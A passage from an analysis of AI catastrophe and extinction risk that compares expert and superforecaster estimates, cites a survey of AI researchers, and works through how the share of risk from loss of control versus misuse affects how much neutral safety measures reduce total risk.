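| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.13% | 0.8% | 24% |
| Experts, extinction | 3% | 1% | 23% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.01% | 11% |

The experts put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe about six times as high as the superforecasters did, but the combined reductions in catastrophic risk are similar for the two groups. The estimate depends on the ratio between the dangers, and the groups disagreed much less about that ratio than about the size of each danger. For extinction, the superforecasters considered pathogens a far smaller part of the risk, so measures against misuse would reduce it less.

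These comparisons are rough. The pathogen figures include attacks without AI, and the AI figures don't separate loss of control from misuse. The forecasts also predate the models that made both dangers more immediate.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A different group, asked about the same outcome if caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes together, so the answers can't give an exact share for loss of control. But they suggest many researchers consider it a large part of the most extreme risk.

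The shares probably depend most on how catastrophe is defined. Most governments would call an epidemic that killed 100,000 people a catastrophe, and terrorists or laboratory accidents could much more plausibly cause that than extinction. With such a low threshold, misuse could deserve about 60 units, and neutral measures could remove around 40 percent of the risk. If only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity count, the tournament's figures suggest a reduction of 11 to 24 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would put nearly all the weight on loss of control and expect an even smaller reduction.

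The shares will also change as AI advances. Suppose stronger models double the risk from loss of control from 50 to 100 units while the other risks stay the same. Total risk without the measures rises from 100 to 150. The measures now remove 29 units, more than before, but the remaining 121 still exceed the original 100. To hold the total at 100, the measures would have to cut the risk from loss of control by 31 percent instead of 10.
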